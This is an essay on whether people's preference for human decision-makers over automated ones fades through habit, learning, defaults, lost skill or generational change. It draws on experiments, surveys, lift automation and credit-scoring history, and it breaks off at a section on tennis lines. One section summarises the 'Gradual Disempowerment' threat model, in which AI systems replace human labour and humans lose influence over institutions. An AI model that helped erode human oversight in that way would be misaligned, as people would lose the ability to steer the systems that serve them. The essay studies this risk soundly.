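# Whether people's preference for human control over decisions fades with habit and across generations

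## What a preference for human control is and how it can change

A preference for human control is a wish for a person to make a particular decision even though a machine could make it. People have this preference in medicine, hiring, lending, teaching and many smaller matters, and some will accept a worse or slower result to have a person decide. Adults are getting used to automated decisions and children now grow up with them, so a preference that looks firm in a survey today may be much weaker in twenty years, though it may also stay the same.

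A bank can have either a loan officer or a scoring program decide on a loan application. An applicant who asks for a human could mean several things. She may want to choose a loan herself from the offers on the market instead of letting software choose for her. She may accept that someone else decides whether she gets the money, but want a person to make that decision. Or she may not care who decides and only want a person to talk to.

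The first two wishes are about who decides. *Control preference* here covers both, and means how much a person wants a human, themselves or another, to make a decision that a machine could make. The wish for company or service is separate, though it often occurs alongside them. *Delegation* means letting an automated system make a decision, or routinely following its advice.

Researchers can easily mistake people's wish to make their own decisions for a dislike of machines. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payoffs, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants were asked separately how willing they were to delegate the decision to an AI agent and to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, and were more willing to delegate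 to the AI than to the human. If the experiments had offered only the AI, the same reluctance would have looked like *algorithm aversion*, which means choosing a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well. However, these participants started out with the decision in their own hands, whereas a loan applicant or an emergency room patient usually never had it and can only hope that a human, or an AI, will be the one to decide.

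The wish for human service has to be tested separately. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, gave participants a choice between two service channels. In one, the customer waits for a human server, who always solves the problem. In the other, a bot answers at once but has a known chance of failing, in which case the customer joins a second queue. Some participants knew which channel was the bot, while others saw only the waits and the odds. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of knowing which server is human from ordinary impatience.

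Doing a task is also different from having the final say over it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had already used AI. Each saw nine scenarios from a pool of 45, ranging from booking travel to support in emotional distress. Respondents were more willing to automate communication and travel than anything involving their health or profession. In their written answers, they often wanted AI to carry out much of a task while a person kept oversight or final authority. Someone can therefore hand over nearly all the work of a task and still prefer human control just as strongly, so rising use of AI alone is weak evidence that the preference is fading.

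### Putting a price on control

People can tell a pollster that humans should decide without giving anything up. Economists therefore look for the *control premium*, which is the money, accuracy or time a person gives up to keep a decision in human hands. But a person may also keep a decision because they expect to gain by deciding better than anyone else would, so an experiment has to remove that motive.

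Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value making a decision themselves. They paired participants as principal and agent. Whoever held the decision right chose a project and decided how much costly effort to put into it, with more effort making success likelier. The principal started with the right and named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give it up. At that threshold she should be indifferent between keeping the right and delegating it. Each option was in effect a lottery with known payoffs and chances, so the experimenters later had the principals value the same lotteries with no decision right attached. If the right mattered only for the money it brought, the two lotteries would be worth the same to her. A large majority of principals valued the delegation lottery more. They had required a better deal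 to give up the right than money alone would justify, and the difference is the value they placed on deciding.

In that experiment, the right to decide also brought power over someone else's earnings. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) removed that element in *The Control Premium*. Their participants previewed logic questions for fifteen seconds each, some from a quiz they would take themselves and some from an anonymous partner's quiz, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. They learned only afterwards that they would then make a series of choices between two bets. One bet paid $20 if the participant answered a certain question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed the participant's earlier estimates beside the bets.

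If a participant gives herself a chance *p* of being right and her partner a chance *q*, betting on herself costs her 20 × (*q* − *p*) dollars in expectation. With estimates of 55% and 60%, she gives up a dollar of expected earnings to have the outcome depend on her own answer. Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the decisions, whereas people with the same stated beliefs who cared only about money would have done so in 56.4%. The average participant was willing to sacrifice between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets for control.

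Participants varied a good deal around this average. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reported that more than 80% of participants followed a rule of thumb, betting on themselves whenever the cost stayed below some fixed amount. The most common amount was zero, but more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and a few would pay to avoid control. Extra information about the partner's ability did little to shrink the premium, so unease about unknown odds does not seem to explain it. Another group of participants, who never estimated any chances, bet on themselves even more often. The experimenters suspect that seeing the numbers on the screen had embarrassed the other participants out of an even larger premium. That is plausible, but because the second group never stated their beliefs, nobody can tell how much of their behaviour was overconfidence.

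These results don't settle whether a preference for human control over machine control fades. Participants in both experiments chose between themselves and another person, so they paid a premium to decide, or to rely on themselves, and this applies only partly to a patient who wants a doctor instead of a program. Each experiment also measured the premium only once. A session in the quiz experiment lasted about eighty minutes, long enough to show that a premium exists but far too short to show whether it wears off.

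### What people believe and what they want

Research on AI agents raises the same problem of interpretation. In the negotiation study *Choose Your Agent* (2026), many participants preferred an AI adviser, which left the bargaining to them, to an AI delegate that would have bargained for them and earned them more. One who chose the adviser explained, "I still have full control". Another, who turned the AI down altogether, said, "I don't trust AI bots". The paper counts both remarks as hallmarks of algorithm aversion, but the first is about control and the second is about trust. Given proof that the delegate earns more, the first participant might still keep the adviser, while the second might change their mind immediately.

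The preference for human control that people show in their behaviour depends partly on their beliefs about performance, but part of it would remain even if they knew the machine was better. If *b* is the machine's advantage as the person sees it, and *c* is the amount they would give up to have a human decide anyway, both in dollars, they delegate to the machine when *b* is larger than *c*.

Suppose the loan applicant thinks the program would find her terms worth $200 more than the officer would, but having the officer decide is worth $300 to her. She asks for the officer. If she then reads a convincing comparison and concludes that the program's advantage is really $400, she switches, though having a human decide is still worth $300 to her. This is *belief updating*, a change in willingness to delegate because a person has learned how well the machine performs. Suppose instead that she learns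 nothing about performance, but after some years of dealing with such programs, having the officer decide is worth only $100 to her. She switches in this case too. This is *habituation*, a fall in resistance caused by repeated exposure itself, with the machine's performance unchanged. She would also end up using the program, with both values unchanged, if the bank closed its loan desk, and the bank's records would look the same in all three cases.

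Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults to rate jobs from a list of 940 occupations, first with AI as it stood and then imagining an AI that outdid human workers at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Much of the resistance therefore rests on beliefs about AI's performance and gives way when people imagine it performing better. A small set of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits no matter how well the AI performed.

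These figures are an imperfect measure of people's preference for human control over decisions. Respondents were judging whether AI should do whole jobs, and a person can object to that because people need work, without having a view on who should make decisions. Some respondents may also not have believed in the superior machine they were asked to imagine, so their doubts about its performance would look like objections of principle. Friis and Riley's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), describes objections of principle as persisting "regardless of capability". That covers improvements in the machines, but not the effect of living with them for twenty years. Habit could still weaken an objection that evidence of better performance would not change.

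If people still prefer human control after seeing good evidence, that preference is not a mistake for education to correct. Someone who knowingly pays to have a human decide is getting something they want. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, warns against treating all resistance as irrational, because some of it expresses concern for agency or dignity.

### Why it matters whether the preference lasts

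Much of the interest in this question comes from an argument about why institutions serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But the systems also need people in order to run, and that need does much to keep them serving human interests without anyone noticing. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. Governments that live on oil revenue depend on their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

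AI could remove that need by doing most of the labour and thinking. Wages would then stop being people's main source of money, a state could live on taxes from AI profits, and a security force would no longer require recruits who might refuse an order. Competition adds to the pressure, because firms and countries that insist on human oversight fall behind those that do not. Losses of human influence in one area spread to others, as when companies use economic power to shape policy and public opinion. All this can happen without any AI plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and might never get it back.

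*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this one take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Demand for human deciders matters even if progress is interrupted, because machines can already make many of the decisions that people still make.

Such demand could slow the replacement of human decision-makers. A bank still needs human loan officers if its customers insist on them, and a court system still needs human judges if voters won't accept automated ones. Kulveit and colleagues list cultural norms in favour of human agency among the possible remedies, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value such measures sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them.

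In the loan example, *b* grows as the machines improve. If the program's known advantage rises from $200 to $1,000 while *c* stays at $300, the applicant eventually delegates, even though her preference is as strong as before. The brake can also fail because the bank, not the customer, chooses who decides. Fading is another way it can fail, and it matters most where *c* is only slightly larger than *b*, since a small drop in *c* then changes the choice. Where people would refuse the machine at any price, their preference would have to change a great deal before their behaviour changed.

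### Routes by which the preference could change

Repeated use is the most obvious way the preference could change. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task were more inclined to automate it. Habituation could explain this, but so could belief updating, and the same pattern would appear if people who never minded machines were the first to try them.

A population's average view can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with other views come of age. This is called *cohort replacement*. To detect it, researchers have to distinguish the effects of how old people are (*age effects*), of events that affect everyone at one time (*period effects*), and of when people were born (*cohort effects*). For example, a notorious failure of an automated system could have a period effect, pushing the average view towards human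 deciders while every other influence pushed it the other way.

Influence from AI systems themselves is the least familiar way this preference can change. People now talk with AI assistants as they work out what they want, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them.

Most economic models treat preferences as *exogenous*, meaning fixed from outside the model. A preference is *endogenous* when it changes with what happens inside the model, for instance when delegating today makes a person more willing to delegate tomorrow.

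An endogenous preference need not keep moving in one direction. It may have an *anchor*, a level to which a person's control preference tends to return when exposure stops. It may also be an *adaptive preference*, one that has shifted to fit the available options, as when the applicant whose bank closed its loan desk comes to feel that she never much wanted an officer. While the desk stays closed, neither her behaviour nor her survey answers will show whether she has lost the old wish or would feel it again if an officer were available. A fair test would be to reopen the desk with the officer's price and the program's record unchanged.

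## How repeated use changes one person's willingness to delegate

A loan applicant who insists on a human officer this year may be content with a scoring program in five years. Perhaps she has grown used to the program and it no longer bothers her. She may also have learned how well it performs, stopped checking its results, kept an option the bank preselected, or lost the skill of comparing loans herself. Familiarity would weaken her preference for a human decision. The other explanations could change her choice without changing that preference, by affecting her beliefs or making it harder to go back to a human.

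Few researchers have followed the same people long enough to tell these explanations apart. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, notes a lack of long-term studies of trust after prolonged use. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that most research on everyday delegation records what people intend to do or say they do, not how much they rely on AI when a decision matters. AI systems are also improving faster than researchers can study them, according to Time (2026).

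### Familiarity

People often come to like things they encounter repeatedly, even when they learn nothing new about them. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. If it applies to automated decisions, a program that seemed cold at first will feel ordinary after enough use, and *c*, the amount the applicant would give up to have a human decide, will fall. This is habituation in the strict sense. Repetition can also irritate people, as it does with automated telephone menus, so *c* could rise instead.

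*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 110 people who already had an AI companion as they got to know a generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw the new chatbot much as they saw their existing companion. People can apparently get used to an unfamiliar system within weeks, at least if they already have a similar one. But someone can feel close to a chatbot without wanting it to make decisions for them, and may still want a doctor to decide about an operation.

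### Learning how well the system performs

People also learn about a system by using it, and experiments on repeated use usually give them plenty of information. Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider (2022), in *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time*, showed 474 people 21 real crowdfunding projects, three at a time, over seven rounds. In each round, participants had 120 points to stake on which projects would reach their funding goals. They could place the stakes themselves or delegate the decision to an algorithm that was right about 90% of the time. They gained the points staked on correct predictions, lost those staked on wrong ones, and were paid their total in real money. After every round, they saw how much they had won and how the algorithm would have done.

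In the control group, people used the algorithm in half of the first two rounds and in 67% of the last two. Use also rose significantly among people who paid a small fee each time, people who received a small bonus, and people who could slightly adjust the algorithm's stakes. Freisinger and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion seems to be temporary.

The whole session took about fifteen minutes, though, and the feedback repeatedly showed participants how the algorithm compared with them. The upward trend remained after a statistical adjustment for each participant's previous choice and winnings, and for whether the algorithm had just made a mistake. But that adjustment covers only the preceding round, and participants could remember earlier rounds too.

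Another group read before starting that earlier participants who mostly used the algorithm had earned €3.11 on average, against €2.40 for those who mostly did not. This group used the algorithm in 73% of the first two rounds and 77% of the last two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If familiarity alone made people use the algorithm more, this group's use should have risen as well. Its members already knew how well the algorithm performed and had less to learn, so belief updating fits the results better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the group's use started high and had less room to rise. Some members may also have followed the crowd, since they had read in the same message that most earlier participants chose the algorithm.

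People can also learn the wrong thing. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 participants. In the first, people with experience of the task gave advice, and they tended to favour the option that came out ahead most often, even when it paid less on average. In the other four, participants chose repeatedly between lotteries without being told the odds, and could use this human advice or an algorithm's. Some algorithms aimed for the highest average payoff, and others for the option that came out ahead most often.

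Suppose one lottery pays $2 more than another nine times out of ten and $30 less the tenth time. Over ten rounds it leaves the player $12 worse off, yet an adviser who recommends it looks right in nine of them. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, favoured options of this kind, and many dropped the source they had preferred at first. The strength of this preference depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was right more often. So experience will not reliably lead people to the better adviser. They could abandon a program that makes frequent small mistakes but avoids rare disasters for a human who is usually right but occasionally makes a disastrous choice.

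The effect of an algorithm's mistakes also depends on when they happen. In the crowdfunding experiment, every group used the algorithm less in round four, after seeing it go wrong, but use then recovered. Freisinger and colleagues cite previous research in which early errors put people off more than later ones.

An early error can make a person stop delegating to a program that she would have kept using if the error had come later. Suppose a new user guesses that a program is right three times in four, and is only as confident in that guess as if she had seen four decisions. If the program's first decision is wrong, her estimate drops to three in five, or 60%. If the error comes after sixteen correct decisions, her estimate drops only from 95% to about 90%. Someone who keeps watching will reach the same 90% after sixteen correct decisions and one error, whatever their order. But a user who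 abandons any program she rates below 70% will leave after the early error and never see the sixteen correct decisions.

The crowdfunding participants could change their minds again because the experimenters showed them the algorithm's results even when they hadn't used it. A patient who gives up on a symptom checker doesn't see how it would have performed afterwards. One bad first experience can therefore keep the patient from delegating for years, even though their preference for a human is no stronger than before. People don't always abandon a tool that makes errors, especially if it is useful. In a study by the AI company Anthropic, cited by Time and based on more than 80,000 responses, nearly half of lawyers mentioned encountering unreliable AI firsthand, but lawyers also reported the highest rates of benefit to their decision-making.

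### When the tool improves as well

Sometimes the system changes along with the user. DoubleAgents, an AI system for organising seminars, proposes whom to contact, drafts the emails, and asks the organiser about anything its rules don't cover. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten people use it for about an hour on each of two consecutive days to fill four dates with four simulated speakers.

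On a seven-point scale, participants' comfort with letting the system plan rose from roughly 5 to 6.5, and their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8. Their comfort with letting it send emails without their approval was much lower but also rose, from about 3 to 4.3. It did not change significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. Long and colleagues suggest that these emails require judging what is missing, which users find hard to write down as a rule.

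During this time, the system was turning users' edits into templates and their decisions into rules, so on the second day it behaved more as they wanted. Participants noticed this, and one expected to intervene less "if it can demonstrate that it's consistently able to do it correctly". That participant was describing a change in belief about the system's reliability. The study had only ten participants, all daily users of generative AI, but this design could not separate the effects of growing familiarity from those of a better tool even with a much larger sample.

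Long and colleagues also had two organisers use DoubleAgents for three real events, over periods of four to twelve days. Both said it helped. They gave comments but no before-and-after ratings of their comfort, and they kept the power to approve every action. One organiser went back to practising with simulated speakers because real life had proved so complicated.

### Ceasing to check

A person who uses a reliable system for long enough tends to watch it less closely, which researchers call *automation complacency*. This can be reasonable. Suppose checking a program's answer takes time worth $4 to the user, and an error she misses costs her $100. If the program errs one time in ten, checking saves her $10 on average, so it is worth the time. If it errs one time in fifty, checking saves only $2 on average, so skipping it is better.

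But once she stops checking, she also stops finding errors. If an update or an unusual case pushes the error rate back up to one in ten, she will still think it is one in fifty. She will be as willing to delegate as before, because nothing in her daily use corrects that belief.

Use without checking may raise confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who took an AI system's advice wrote more detailed answers than those who didn't use it, but they failed to check the output thoroughly and missed key information. Their confidence did not reliably reflect how well they had checked. The more closely their answers followed the advice, the more confident they were afterwards, both in the AI and in themselves. This link between following the advice and confidence is a correlation, and people who trusted the AI from the start may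 have copied more.

A person can rely too much on AI without wanting human control any less. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than an attitude: accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating when one shouldn't. The distinction matters for the many people who told Wheeler and colleagues that AI could do the work as long as a person kept oversight. One of them could approve every output without reading it and still sincerely report that humans must have the final say, even though she would no longer be exercising that control.

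Delegation can also make people vigilant rather than complacent. *When AI works, employees worry* argues that employees who hand work to an AI remain answerable for the result, so although they save some effort, they may keep thinking about whether the work is going well. Complacency is probably more of a danger where nobody will hold the user to account, or where errors take years to show.

A system's design also affects willingness to delegate. One DoubleAgents user reported only skimming its other features, trusting the system to flag any case it could not handle. In a separate test, Long and colleagues found that its flagging was right 93% of the time. Users who no longer check for themselves would have difficulty catching the remaining mistakes.

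### Defaults and lost skill

People often stay with an option because leaving it takes effort. An applicant who values having a human decide at $300 and the program's better terms at only $200 chooses the officer. The bank then makes the program the default and requires anyone who wants an officer to fill in a form and wait a week, which she would pay $150 to avoid. She now accepts the program because its better terms and the saved trouble are together worth $350 to her, more than the $300 she still places on a human decision. If the bank dropped the form and the wait, she would go back to the officer the next day.

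After a few loans she may no longer think of using the program as a choice. Long and colleagues give an example of this kind of routine in DoubleAgents. An organiser lets one speaker present by video. The system turns the organiser's answer into a rule for later requests, so it need not consult him when another speaker asks for the same thing. He can still read and change the rules, but only if he remembers to look. His beliefs and preferences may be unchanged. Over time, though, he may come to prefer this arrangement, and then the default will have produced an adaptive preference.

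Skill loss makes delegation harder to reverse. Suppose the applicant used to choose her own loans, even though the program would have done $200 better each time, because deciding for herself was worth $300 to her. Then she let the program choose for some years, perhaps because she was busy. Now she is out of practice and would do $500 worse than the program. She still values deciding at $300, so delegating has become the sensible choice. She is right to believe that the program's advantage has grown, but it has grown only because she lost skill.

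She could take a $1,000 course to win back her old skill. That would bring the program's advantage back down to $200 and make choosing for herself worth a net $100 per loan. She would need more than ten loans to come out ahead, and few people take out that many. She may therefore delegate for the rest of her life even though she wants control as much as before. The same thing can happen to a profession. If loan officers have spent a decade approving whatever the program recommends, an applicant who wants an officer gains less from getting one.

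Without a comparison group, it is hard to establish how quickly people lose skills in this way. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people three times over six months about how they solve problems with generative AI. Their pilot had between 21 and 36 people in each wave and no control group, so it can suggest questions but cannot show that AI use caused any change. A good test would have to take the AI away for a while and compare how well people perform alone with how well similar people who never had it perform.

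### A panel in which willingness reportedly fell

Americans reportedly became less willing to delegate tasks to AI over ten months, although their willingness should have grown if continued use normally led to acceptance. A summary from the podcast network WRKdefined describes a six-wave study of more than 1,000 people, in which willingness fell markedly for personal writing and stayed fairly stable for professional writing. The data appears to be in the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* (2026), which holds Americans' answers to surveys conducted every two months between September 2024 and July 2025.

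The summary does not name the institute, though the study design matches the institute's. It gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how large the decline was, and it does not explain how the researchers accounted for people who dropped out. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* outlines an analysis of the institute's panel but reports no results, and the institute lists several analyses as still in progress. For now, the decline is a reason to doubt that use always increases acceptance, but the evidence is too limited to support a stronger conclusion.

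About half the panel or more had left by the sixth wave. Ehrhardt counts 1,007 participants in the first wave and 434 in the sixth. Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, a draft description of the same data, gives 514 for the sixth wave. The two may have applied different exclusion rules.

When this many people drop out of a survey, the average can change even if nobody's answers do. Suppose the 514 people who stayed had an average willingness to delegate of 2.3 on a four-point scale in the first wave, and the 493 who later left averaged 2.7. The first wave would average about 2.5. If everyone who stayed gave the same answer again, the last wave would average 2.3.

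The panel's make-up changed over the study. Participants gave their age, education and income only once, at the start, so changes in those averages can come only from people leaving. By Henestrosa's figures, those missing from the sixth wave averaged about 37 years old, against 40 for those who remained, and were slightly better educated and better off. The share of AI users rose from 76% to 89%, as users fell from about 766 to 459 and non-users from 241 to 55. Some non-users must have taken up AI, or non-users must have left at a higher rate than users. If people reluctant to delegate were more likely to leave, drop-out would have made a fall in willingness look smaller rather than causing it.

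Ehrhardt plans to compare each person's answers with their own average over time. This removes the problem in the example, because people who leave no longer change the average. But it cannot show what happened to them after they left, and people who have grown tired of AI may well stop answering surveys about it.

Even a real fall in willingness to delegate would be hard to interpret. In *Handing over the Pen*, Luther and Kimmerle describe one of the panel's measures, in which participants chose how much AI help they wanted with eight writing tasks. The tasks listed in the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Database API Reference* (2025) include a work email, a job application, a condolence card and a personal letter. People may want to write a condolence card themselves because it is supposed to come from them. That preference is weak evidence about whether they want a human to decide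 on a loan. They may also have discovered that AI writes poor condolence cards, or that friends can tell when AI wrote one, which would be a change in their beliefs rather than their preferences.

A second measure is more directly about decisions, but it mixes what people want with what they believe about AI. It is the average of participants' ratings of ten statements. One statement is about feeling relieved if AI took over the participant's decisions, another is that AI will eventually decide better than humans in most areas, and a third is that using AI for decisions saves time. Someone who became more impressed by AI but less willing to let it make her decisions could therefore get the same score as before.

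The reported fall and the rise in the crowdfunding experiment can both be real. Crowdfunding stakes have a score, so participants could see after each round that the algorithm had done better, whereas a personal letter has no score. People may also notice more of AI's weaknesses in ten months of use than in fifteen minutes, and newspaper coverage may have changed their views in the meantime. Like DoubleAgents, the panel did not hold the AI constant, because its participants used commercial systems that companies kept updating.

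### Separating habit from everything else

An experiment could keep the machine's accuracy from improving and control when its errors occur. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* shows part of the method. Clinicians worked through 21 fictional patients in sequence, and for each one accepted or rejected an AI recommendation whose correctness the researchers had fixed in advance.

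A test of habituation would need a longer run and a comparison group. Suppose researchers recruit people who regularly submit small claims for payment, and truthfully tell them all that a human reviewer and a program each decide 80% of such claims correctly. They also show everyone the same long list of past decisions, so that there is little left to learn. For three months, the program decides the claims of one randomly assigned group, and human reviewers decide those of the other. The program and the reviewers both reply in writing after the same delay, so that a wish for company or faster service doesn't affect the comparison. Participants never judge the claims themselves, so they have no skill to lose.

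At the end, every participant chooses whether the human or the program will decide the next claims, at a range of prices. A participant who chooses the human when the human costs $2 more than the program, but not when the human costs $3 more, has a control premium between $2 and $3. The two groups started alike and saw equally good decisions, so if the premium is lower among those who had used the program, familiarity is the most likely reason. The researchers should also ask both groups how accurate they think each decider is, in case their beliefs have diverged.

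To study early errors, the researchers could split the program group in two. Both halves would get sixty decisions, twelve of them wrong, but one half would see six of the errors in the first ten decisions. A lasting gap in willingness to delegate would show that early errors matter even when people cannot stop using the program.

By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups takes about 256 people in each. If half of them drop out, as in the Tübingen panel, the researchers must recruit about 1,024 in total, close to the number that panel began with. Recruiting more people does not remove the bias from dropout, because if those who hate the program quit, the rest of its group will seem to have got used to it. The researchers should therefore pay most of the fee for the final session and measure the premium even for participants who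 stopped submitting claims.

Researchers should then measure the premium again after participants have gone six months without using the program. If it has returned to its starting level, exposure changed people's preferences only temporarily. If it has stayed low, three months of use changed what they want for at least six months.

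## What happened to the demand for humans in earlier technologies

A preference for human decision-makers might take decades to fade, but experiments and panel studies cover only minutes or months. Earlier technologies provide a longer record. Passengers once wanted an operator in the lift, banks relied on a loan officer's judgement, and tennis matches had line judges. Machines have since taken over much of this work. But genetically modified food still meets strong resistance decades after it reached the shops, and so does the idea of human cloning.

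To compare these cases, it helps to know what the human decided, who objected and how strongly, how long the objections lasted, and what ended them or kept them going. The records are patchy, and often show when the human's role ended but not whether people had stopped wanting a human by then.

### Lifts without operators

Early lift operators worked the doors, chose where to stop, brought the car level with each floor by hand, and could pass waiting passengers when the car was full. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), a story on American public radio, gives the popular account of what happened next. Lifts that needed no operator existed by 1900, but people hated them. They stepped in, saw nobody at the controls and stepped out again.

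In 1945, 15,000 lift operators and service workers went on strike in New York, Time reported, tying up skyscrapers including the Empire State Building. According to Henn, the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded a change. Manufacturers then tried to reassure the public about driverless lifts with advertisements that showed children pressing the buttons and grandmothers riding safely. Inside the lifts, a recorded voice told passengers what to do, and a big red button let them stop the car. Henn says that after driverless lifts were invented, the public took more than fifty years to accept them.

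Public resistance probably explains only part of that delay. The first push-button lifts suited private houses and small apartment buildings, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. In the second part of the series, Gray writes that passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, that the lift answered one call at a time, and that it could stop level with the floor only if it moved slowly. Lifts with these limits could not have served a busy office building.

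Engineers at the lift manufacturer Otis solved the problems of levelling and of handling multiple calls in the 1920s. Driverless lifts could save owners money, since running two lifts around the clock took four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Even so, owners installed fully driverless lifts mostly in buildings with light traffic, and passengers still worked the doors by hand. Some busier buildings had an operator at rush hour and push buttons the rest of the day.

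As late as 1950, an Otis construction supervisor named Joshua Shirley thought driverless lifts impractical in busy offices. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes his patented alternative, in which an operator at a ground-floor console would watch the passengers by closed-circuit television, ask where they were going and press the buttons for them. Otis later installed a system in Evanston, Illinois, that it said was the first to make self-service practical in busy office buildings, according to Time's *Goods & Services*. It cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators.

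For much of those fifty years, then, owners of busy buildings had no good driverless lift available. Clearer evidence of resistance comes from the 1950s, when the machines were ready. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 New Yorker article that described the public as still "leery" of self-service. Most lifts going into big new buildings could run by themselves, but owners kept operators in them until tenants seemed confident enough to press the buttons. That year, Westinghouse introduced a recorded "Phantom Voice" to help them. One of its messages told passengers to be calm because a protective device was in operation. The New Yorker's writer, however, preferred a lift with a recorded voice to one with a talkative operator.

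The change was then fairly quick. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (Realtime 1960s, 1963) reports a union president's estimate that the number of lift operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, a drop of about 70%. Some young women were still afraid to board an empty lift and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside. They seem to have missed the operator's protection rather than his control over where the lift stopped. Some buildings responded by installing cameras for the doorman to monitor.

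Building owners decided whether to replace lift operators, and wages gave them a strong reason to do so. The owners of the Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, which implies a saving of about $6,150 a year per operator. Nobody seems to have asked passengers what they would have paid to keep an operator. Most people today would probably find one odd, so the preference for a human operator appears to have faded. But it may have faded only after the operators left, in which case the preference did little to delay their removal.

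### Credit scores in place of a loan officer's judgement

Deciding whether someone deserves a loan is much closer to the decisions that people now want to keep from AI. In the early twentieth century, credit managers at American shops interviewed applicants about their money and private lives, and observed their manners and dress. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) explains that they believed character predicted repayment.

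The strongest recorded resistance to credit scoring came from lenders rather than borrowers. In 1941, doctoral student David Durand used statistics to work out which borrowers repaid, and the industry largely ignored him. In 1958, the new firm Fair Isaac offered to explain credit scoring to the fifty biggest lenders, and only one replied, according to Rona-Tas's *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*. Credit managers did not want to give up judging character, and scoring threatened to devalue their expertise. Most loan records were also still on paper, which was a practical obstacle.

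Large retail chains began using credit scores in the 1960s, as they computerised their records, but banks held back. At congressional hearings in 1974, an industry representative warned that formal criteria would take away a lender's freedom to choose its borrowers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed that year, and its amendments barred lenders from using race, sex and other personal traits, and regulators distinguished "statistically sound" methods from all others. This soon gave lenders a reason to give up some of their freedom, because a lender accused of discrimination could now point to its formula. Kiviat reports that by the end of the 1970s lenders used scores in 20% to 30% of credit decisions. Scoring spread to mortgages after 1995, when Freddie Mac, a government-chartered company that buys home loans from lenders, began using scores to classify them.

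Lenders may also have come to believe that scores predicted better, but they had little direct evidence. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fully check either its officers or its formula. Rona-Tas notes that a 1979 article often cited in favour of scoring admitted that nobody had reported a direct comparison of the two. A later review of 136 studies, only five of them related to economics, found that formulas did better in up to half and humans did better in at most one in seven. Legal protection and lower costs could explain the switch even if lenders had learned nothing new about accuracy. In the early 1970s, Bank of America took about a week to decide on a credit card application.

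People also remained involved in lending. Kiviat cites research on banks and credit unions in which lenders looked for the reasons behind a poor score and took politeness and punctuality as signs of character. An application today may therefore be decided by a score, a person, or a person interpreting a score.

Applicants have not clearly come to accept automated decisions. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) asked 4,073 American adults in September and October 2025 how comfortable they would be with AI in various situations. Thirty years after credit scoring entered mortgage lending, 20% of those to whom the question applied were at least somewhat comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgage applications, and 46% were very uncomfortable. However, some respondents may not have connected "AI" with the familiar credit score, and others may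 have been picturing a system with far more power.

People who had knowingly been through an automated credit decision were more evenly divided, with 37% feeling positive about it and 34% negative. Experience may not be the reason, since people who got the loan had cause to feel positive, and many of these decisions were probably about smaller sums than a mortgage. Comfort with AI choosing a route does not seem to carry over to decisions about money, even among people who use AI elsewhere. Among people who had recently used a chatbot, 47% were very comfortable with AI giving them driving directions, compared with 25% of other people. For an algorithm that sets car insurance premiums from driving data, the figures were 6% and 4%.

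In Europe, the law is now bringing the human option back. Under a new consumer credit directive, borrowers should have the right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess them, according to the European Parliament. The directive covers loans of up to €100,000, with some exceptions (Library of Congress, *European Union*, 2023), and member states must apply it from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). If lenders count the requests, researchers will learn how many borrowers still want a person when they can have one. They would need to separate borrowers who ask before the decision from those who ask after a refusal, who may only want a different decision.

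### Tennis lines and baseball's strike zone

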